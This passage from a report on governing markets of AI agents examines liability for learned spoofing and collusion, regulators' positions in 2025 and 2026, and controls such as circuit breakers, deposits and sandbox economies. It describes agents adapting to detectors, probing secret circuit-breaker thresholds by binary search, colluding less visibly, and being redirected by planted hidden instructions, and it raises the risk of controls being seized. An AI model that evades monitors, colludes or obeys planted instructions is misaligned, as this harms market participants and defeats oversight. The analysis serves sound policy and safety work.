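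A narrower rule would be based on how traders limit competition. In a 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who discusses whether to define collusion as high prices that sellers maintain through rewards and punishments. A regulator could test for this in a simulator by forcing one agent to trade more and checking whether the others retaliate. Traders who were just pessimistic about the share would have no reason to retaliate. However, the test would also clear agents that avoid large orders because of a learning mistake, as in the noisy markets.

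The draft also compares agents that share a biased algorithm to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. This comparison might bring some cases under existing competition law, though a prosecutor would probably still have to show that the firms knew what the shared software was doing.

Spoofing raises a similar problem for effects-based rules. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that only intent separates a manipulative trade from an ordinary one, and that the law should therefore not ban manipulation through real trades. Their conclusion goes too far for spoofing, since a fill rate of 0.08% is strong evidence of intent even without emails. It is more persuasive when there is only a single cancelled order. Regulators who judge by effects will usually need a long record of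 an agent's behaviour, and the harm continues while they collect it.

### A duty to test and supervise

A firm could also be at fault for failing to take reasonable care, whatever it intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should apply objective standards, such as whether the people who design and use a program took reasonable care to reduce its risks. A duty to test programs has the advantage of applying before anyone has lost money.

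European trading firms must already test their algorithms before using them and after every material change. In a briefing, ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider among the changes that should make a firm consider new tests. It also warns that small adjustments can add up. If ten recalibrations each make an agent's orders 5% larger, the orders end up 63% larger, though no single change looked important.

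A backtest on past prices can't reveal spoofing, and a simulator can reveal it only if its traders react roughly as real ones do. Learning agents can also adapt to the detectors that regulators and firms use. So a firm might pass every required test, still release a harmful agent, and then cite the tests as proof that it had been careful.

Stricter duties also cost money, and not everyone agrees that they are needed. An Oxford law thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), disputes the assumption that algorithmic trading has meaningfully increased the risk of manipulation. But the thesis predates most of the experiments in which agents learned to spoof without instructions, and a duty to test seems better suited to such agents than to deliberate schemes by human traders.

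### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm that uses an agent pays for any harm the agent causes, however careful the firm was. Anat Lior argues for this in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) by comparing AI systems to employees, since employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work. Steven Shavell argued more generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a duty of care makes people do a risky activity carefully, but strict liability also makes them consider whether to do it at all.

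Suppose an agent would earn a firm $70,000 more than a simpler program. Without testing, there is a 10% chance that the agent will cost other traders $2 million, for an average loss of $200,000. Testing costs $50,000 and reduces the chance to 2% and the average loss to $40,000.

| Rule | Firm's best choice | Firm's average gain | Others' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for intended harm | Use the agent untested | $70,000 | $200,000 |
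| Duty to test, with a large fine | Test it, then use it | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability, all harm detected | Don't use it | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability, a fifth of cases detected | Use it untested | $30,000 | $160,000 |

Even after testing, the agent harms others more than it benefits the firm. A duty to test still allows the firm to use it, while strict liability makes it unprofitable. But strict liability depends heavily on surveillance, as the last row shows. If regulators detect only one case in five, the untested agent costs the firm an average of $40,000 in compensation. Testing would save only $32,000 of that, less than it costs, so the firm skips it. Regulators could correct this by charging five times the harm in each case they detect, if they knew how many cases they were missing and the firm could afford to pay.

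Bathaee opposes strict liability for AI partly because large companies can absorb unpredictable claims more easily than small ones. Insurance would help, but an insurer would have to estimate how likely an agent is to learn something harmful, with little experience to go on. Even under strict liability, a court would have to define harm and decide whether other traders lost money because the agent misled them or because it was better informed.

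Combining these rules seems more sensible than relying on any one. Prison sentences should depend on intent. A duty to test is easier to enforce when nobody knows how much harm an agent has done. Strict liability is most attractive for patterns such as spoofing, where regulators can identify misleading orders and estimate the losses. It is harder to defend for learned collusion, because the competitive price is usually unknown.

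### Where regulators stood in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, was the first in its annual series to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA defines agents as systems that can complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf and lists that autonomy among the risks.

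InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that devise trading strategies and place orders with varying amounts of human oversight. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, warned that such agents may not fit existing controls. They might exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and their decisions might involve too many steps to trace. The law firm Snell & Wilmer concludes in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act instead of only producing text.

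The other American regulators and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also avoided new rules for AI in this period. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. The FCA said in September 2025 that it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework. None of these steps dealt specifically with trading agents.

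In a more detailed briefing in February 2026, ESMA said that a firm using someone else's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the trading rules, and must be able to stop the algorithm without the provider's consent. The firm should also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which would be difficult if it rents a language model it can't inspect. The briefing isn't binding, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI, although the EU reviews that list every year.

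## Proposals for governing markets made up of AI agents

Most proposals for governing markets made up of AI agents borrow controls from finance, such as trading halts, deposits and identity checks. These are hard to apply without a central exchange, a single price or, in some cases, anyone in charge. A stock exchange can pause trading in a share, and a regulator can order a broker to switch off a program, but nobody has comparable power over thousands of AI agents that shop for their owners on hundreds of separate websites.

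### A price cut that moves everyone

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes one way such a market could fail. In its example, a few companies sell much the same thing, such as insurance or household energy, and AI agents do the shopping. If one company cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it. The company responds to the extra demand by raising its price, so the agents leave together for whichever company is now cheapest, and the cycle repeats there. Reid and colleagues call this "destabilising dynamics".

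An invented example shows when such swings grow and when they die out. Two online grocers, A and B, each deliver 5,000 orders a day at $100 per order. All 10,000 customers use agents that choose a shop every morning. For each dollar of difference in price, the cheaper shop gets 4,000 orders more than its usual 5,000, and the other gets 4,000 fewer. Each shop then sets the next day's price at $100, plus 15 cents for every 1,000 orders above 5,000 or minus 15 cents for every 1,000 below.

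On Monday, A cuts its price to $99.

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's orders | B's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $99.00 | $100.00 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tuesday | $100.60 | $99.40 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Wednesday | $99.28 | $100.72 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Thursday | $100.75 | $99.25 | 0 | 10,000 |

From then on, every customer changes shops every day. The arithmetic is the same as in a crash, except that the direction reverses at each step. If s customers move for each dollar of price difference and each shop adjusts its price by m dollars per order, each price gap is g = 2ms times as large as the last. Here m is 0.00015 and s is 4,000, so g is 1.2 and the swings grow until there are no more customers to move. If only 100 customers moved for each dollar, as might happen when people do their own shopping, g would be 0.03 and the price cut would cause almost no further swings.

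Suppose each shop can cope with losing 500 orders, but throws away $10 of fresh food for every lost order beyond that. A customer who switches alone saves $1, and no food is wasted. When 4,000 customers switch on Monday, they save $4,000 in total, but B throws away $35,000 of food, or $8.75 per switcher. Switching is therefore destabilising, because the harm per customer rises as more customers switch. Yet no agent has misled anyone, and each has done what its owner wanted.

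Today's shopping agents may not compare offers thoroughly enough to cause this. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, most contacted only a few businesses and took the first offer they received. Breeden noted in June that consumers had mainly used agents for recommendations and still made the purchase themselves. But AI companies, payment firms and shops are working to automate the purchase, and most customers would want an agent that compares prices properly.

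### Slowing the switch

Reid and colleagues propose two controls for this problem. The first, taken from *An Economy of AI Agents* by Hadfield and Koh, is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. The second is to monitor how many agents are switching across marketplaces and to pause or slow them when too many act alike.

They expect a delay to both slow and dampen the feedback. In the grocery example, a delay of the same length for everyone would only slow it. If each order took two days to go through, the customers would still arrive together, and each price gap would still be 1.2 times the last. The delay would help by giving the shops more time to notice the problem and change their pricing.

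Spreading the decisions out works better. Suppose a random half of the agents may reconsider each day, while the rest stay with their current shop. On Monday, A's orders rise to only 7,000. On Tuesday, A charges $100.30 and B charges $99.70, and A's orders fall to 4,800. By Wednesday the prices are 6 cents apart and A has 5,020 orders. In general, if a fraction p of the agents reconsider each day, the imbalance in orders is multiplied daily by

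1 − p(1 + g)

The swings die out as long as g is below 2/p − 1. That limit is 1 when everyone reconsiders every day, 3 when half do and 9 when a fifth do.

Under this rule, 2,000 customers who would have saved a dollar have to wait on Monday, though B's food waste falls from $35,000 to $15,000. Customers also still have an incentive to switch, so they may look for a way around the rule.

A could remove much of the incentive without a regulator by limiting how many customers can get its offer. If it offered $99 to only the first 500 new customers, the 501st agent would gain nothing by switching. A shop's price usually doesn't state a quantity, but an offer on a stock exchange always does, such as 200 shares at $10.01, and airlines and hotels already limit their cheapest offers. Agents might race to be among A's first 500, as trading firms race to trade at outdated prices, so A would do better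 to choose the 500 at random.

### Who is in a position to act

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can enforce them. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations use a shared system with agreed rules, such as a marketplace's terms of use. In "open environments", agents meet on the public internet, and each organisation controls only its own agents.

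If both grocers sell through one marketplace, its operator can see all 10,000 choices and limit how many agents may reconsider each day. If they sell through their own websites, neither grocer can measure switching across the market, because A can't tell where its 4,000 new customers came from and B can't tell why it lost them.

A payment network might be best able to observe agents' purchases. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A network could use this to count agents' purchases at each shop. But it would intervene mainly by blocking payments, which would leave some households without groceries.

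A company whose software runs most of the shopping agents could also stagger their price checks. But if it did this alone, its customers would save less than those of a competitor whose agents always switched immediately, so it would lose business. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that agents that limit their use of a shared resource lose out to those that don't, so the shared rules have to enforce the limit.

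The advice for open environments is mostly for organisations to protect themselves. A company can cap how fast its agents act and how much they consume, and set conditions for dealing with parties it doesn't know. The caps limit the company's own losses, but they would do little for the grocers, because each household's agent places just one ordinary order a day.

### A separate economy for agents

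Another approach is to contain problems inside markets built for agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa.

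They expect that by default agents will take part in the existing economy, which would make the agent economy unplanned and highly permeable. They would prefer a designed economy with controlled connections to the existing one. For example, agents could pay each other in a separate currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then be less likely to spread to people's savings.

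Such a barrier can only be partial. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. A separate currency also wouldn't save the grocers' food, because the food is outside the sandbox. They also point out that no single organisation controls how permeable the barrier is, since that depends on what everyone else connects. Brokers' customers have already connected agents to real share trading. Only more modest limits are still possible there, such as Robinhood's rule that an agent can spend only the money in a separate account.

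Tomašev and colleagues want to stop people with better agents from taking most of the benefits inside the sandbox. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same budget and bids for shared resources. For AI agents, these could include computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. The result is fair by Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

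Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and their agents are booking the last two hotel rooms, one by the beach and one by the station. Ana values the beach room at 70 credits and the station room at 20. Ben values them at 50 and 40. Ana should get the beach room, and in one version of the scheme she compensates Ben by paying him c credits. She doesn't envy him if

70 + (100 − c) ≥ 20 + (100 + c)

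which means that c is at most 25. Ben doesn't envy her if

40 + (100 + c) ≥ 50 + (100 − c)

which means that c is at least 5. Any payment from 5 to 25 credits therefore passes the test. If Ben's agent is the better negotiator he may get 25, and if Ana's is better he may get only 5. Equal budgets don't remove the advantage of a more capable agent, as Tomašev and colleagues concede. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

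Equal budgets give people a reason to create extra accounts, known as Sybil identities, because someone with ten accounts would receive 1,000 credits instead of 100. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could already connect more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving credits only to accounts verified as belonging to a unique person, for example through an iris scan or confirmation by people already verified.

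The paper contains no experiment with such an economy. Its most practical recommendation is to start with small supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity, a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or a farming district's water.

### Circuit breakers that respond to agents' activity

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI with general, human-level abilities might first emerge from many specialised agents working together instead of from one powerful model. Safety would then depend partly on the rules of the market where the agents exchange services. They propose four layers of protection: the market's design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They argue that the layers would work well together if they don't all fail for the same reasons.

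The proposed circuit breakers could respond not only to prices but also to a surge in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The operator might first raise transaction costs or slow down particular agents. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem.

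A surge in transactions would be a poor trigger for a circuit breaker in the grocery market, because customers place 10,000 orders on Monday, the same number as the day before, and only change where they shop. The switching rate that Reid and colleagues want to monitor would reveal the problem immediately. But it would also rise if B had sold contaminated food and everyone was right to leave, and freezing customers in place would then do serious harm. Even in the ordinary case, a freeze would let a shop raise its price while its customers couldn't leave.

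Both groups of researchers want to hide the exact triggers so that agents can't stay just below them. Agents could probably work them out, as they could a secret threshold for trading halts. Suppose the operator slows any agent that exceeds a secret limit somewhere between 1 and 1,000 requests a minute. An agent can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and find the limit in about ten attempts, unless the operator keeps changing it.

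### Registered owners, deposits and charges

An operator needs to know who owns an agent before it can penalise anyone. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent digital identity linked to a verified person or company. This would make fraud through multiple accounts much harder, but it wouldn't help in the grocers' case, where all 10,000 customers are real. To find out why the agents moved together, an operator would also need the directory to record which model each one runs on.

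The same paper proposes that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating brings in G dollars and the overseer catches a fraction q of cheats, the deposit must exceed G/q to make cheating unprofitable on average. The dishonest car dealer in the earlier example took $150,000 from six buyers before replacing an account. If the overseer caught one such account in five, the deposit would have to exceed $750,000, which would exclude most honest newcomers too.

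Operators could also charge agents for the harm they do to others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. Adding near-copies makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so an agent would pay a high fee for material that is 95% redundant and a low one for something new. In principle, such a charge makes E part of the agent's own costs. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each setting would need its own way of estimating value.

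Nobody in the grocery market has done anything that would justify taking a deposit, and a charge on switching would have to vary with how many others switch. It is also unclear who should pay for the wasted food. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests treating a group of coordinated agents as one legal entity, much as the law treats a company. That could work for agents under one operator, but it is harder to justify for thousands of households that have never dealt with each other and whose agents only responded to the same price.

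### What central banks have proposed

Financial regulators have been considering similar problems in markets where firms are already accountable. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed AI trading agents in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Reuters (2024), he warned that a neural network could learn the value of amplifying a shock, and said firms must avoid AI strategies for profiting by making markets less stable.

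Hall also wanted firms to train and test these agents in simulated markets with many other agents, as Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* reported. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* adds a warning that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. This makes clear who is accountable, but a firm doesn't have its competitors' agents to test against. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that competing organisations bring their own agents to joint tests.

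In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, and that if it became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later described the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see". Breeden (2026) rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

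In the June speech, Breeden raised one of two possible controls for trading agents as a market-wide guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Regulators could halt all trading without knowing which model was at fault. Switching off only the faulty model would let other traders carry on, but regulators would need to know which firms used it. If those firms included most of the market makers, cutting them off would also remove many of the buyers.

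Breeden's second idea is to include public policy objectives in what the agents try to achieve. For a learning agent, this could mean a reward of

P + wE

where w is the weight on other people's gains and losses. In the earlier spoofing example, the trader made 10 cents and others lost 20. The reward is then 10 − 20w cents, so spoofing no longer pays once w is above 0.5.

A developer would need a substitute for E, which is difficult to find. Byrd's spoofing score apparently missed some of the harm, and volatility can rise even when the average investor gains. A firm that voluntarily gave its agents such a goal would also earn less than competitors that didn't, so regulators would probably have to require it. For a language-model agent that follows instructions, the goal might be a single sentence in its prompt.

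In November 2026, Hall returned to the subject in a speech, *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's stability assessment that month covered payments and investment services as well as trading. It examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

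Much of the official work still concerns how individual firms use AI. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, which it can recommend but not impose. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that good practice within each firm may not be enough, because if many firms rely on models with the same weakness, they could all misjudge the same risks and lend too much or too little to the same borrowers.

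### Comparing the controls

| Control | Who can stop the activity | What they measure | Who is answerable | Effect on the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Exchange or regulator | Prices | Nobody in particular | Interrupts it |
| Tiered circuit breaker | Marketplace operator | Transactions, switching, resource use | Registered owners, if someone can trace the cause | Interrupts it |
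| Spreading decisions out | Marketplace, or the company running the agents | How many agents act at once | Nobody in particular | Postpones it for some users |
| Separate agent economy | Whoever controls the connections | Money and data going in and out | Registered owners | Leaves it, but limits the spread of losses |
| Deposit | Marketplace operator | Proven misconduct | The agent's owner | Removes it if the deposit exceeds G/q |
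| Charge for harm | Marketplace operator | Estimated cost to others | The agent's owner | Removes it if the estimate is right |
| Public goals in the reward | Developer or the firm using the agent | Estimated harm to others | The firm using the agent | Removes it only for the harm measured |

Every control that can remove the profit from an exploitative strategy depends on recognising misconduct or estimating harm. Controls that depend on neither can work sooner and in unfamiliar situations, but they leave the strategy as profitable as before. On the open internet, for most rows of the table, there is nobody to fill the role in the second column.

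### Rules for particular behaviours

A uniform limit can burden useful agents the most. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests a tiny tax on every interaction between agents to discourage them from flooding each other with requests, but acknowledges that this has downsides. Suppose the tax is one cent. A shopping agent that asks 50 shops for a price pays 50 cents, perhaps half of what it saves its owner. Two sellers that keep their prices high by matching each other once a day pay a cent or two. The tax therefore discourages the price comparisons that make collusion harder.

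A rule aimed at a particular behaviour avoids this. The fee for redundant data affects only agents that add redundant data, and batch auctions remove the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster without limiting how much anyone trades. Such rules can also cover strategies that never cross a general threshold, such as two learning agents that trade less than they would under competition. Hall's position on strategies that profit from instability also targets a particular behaviour, though a regulator would have to show where the profit came from. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports his view that finance already has rules for people, and that regulators need to be able to apply them successfully to AI trading agents.

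Reid and colleagues describe how a marketplace might enforce a ban on price-fixing. Sellers would have to monitor their agents' written reasoning, report any plan to keep prices high and withdraw the agents involved. The marketplace would look for matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents responsible. This could catch the vending-machine cartels, whose members discussed their prices openly. But honest sellers also raise prices at the same time when their costs rise, so automatic suspension seems too harsh without further evidence. Reid and colleagues add that training agents to avoid detection in their messages could teach them to collude in less visible ways.

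Specific rules cover only behaviour that someone has anticipated. When blockchain networks hid pending transactions to stop sandwich attacks, bots switched to flooding the networks with speculative trades. A sensible arrangement would use specific rules for known abuses and general limits as a backstop, set high enough that ordinary agents rarely reach them.

### Costs, escape routes and control of the controls

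Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. If customers can't tell which agents are safe, they will tend to choose the cheaper ones, and careful developers will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. A certificate helps most when the buyer benefits from the safety. A household, for example, has little reason to pay extra for an agent that saves a grocer's food.

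Rules that apply in only one place can push activity elsewhere. If a marketplace made half of its customers wait for A's $99 price, A could offer the same price on its own website without a wait. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for common international standards so that harmful agents have no safe haven. Agents can also end up outside a controlled system without their owners choosing it. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, cited by Reid and colleagues, hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend letting agents connect only to approved services, but then an agent can't use a better shop until someone approves it.

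Having a person approve each action would be safer still, but Breeden considers this unrealistic for everything agents do. At 30 seconds each, checking the grocers' 10,000 daily orders would take 83 hours of work a day. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes having AI overseers watch for suspicious activity, a second automated system place temporary holds and gather evidence, and people decide only the hardest cases. Most account freezes would then be automatic, so a false alarm could stop an honest business from trading before a person had looked at the case.

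Whoever runs such a system gains a lot of power. Suppose the grocers' marketplace takes a 5% commission on 10,000 orders a day. If it restricts switching enough to raise the average price by a dollar, it earns an extra $500 a day, and it can describe the restriction as a safety measure. A marketplace that also sells its own groceries could slow down the agents that were leaving its shop. Breeden has a related worry that AI companies and payment systems will each develop their own protocols and shut others out.

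Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people or AI agents could take over central controls and disable them or use them against others. They propose several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene. In the grocery market, an outside body could set the switching limit and publish when and why the marketplace used it. That would make abuse easier to spot but also reveal to the agents much of what the researchers want to keep secret.
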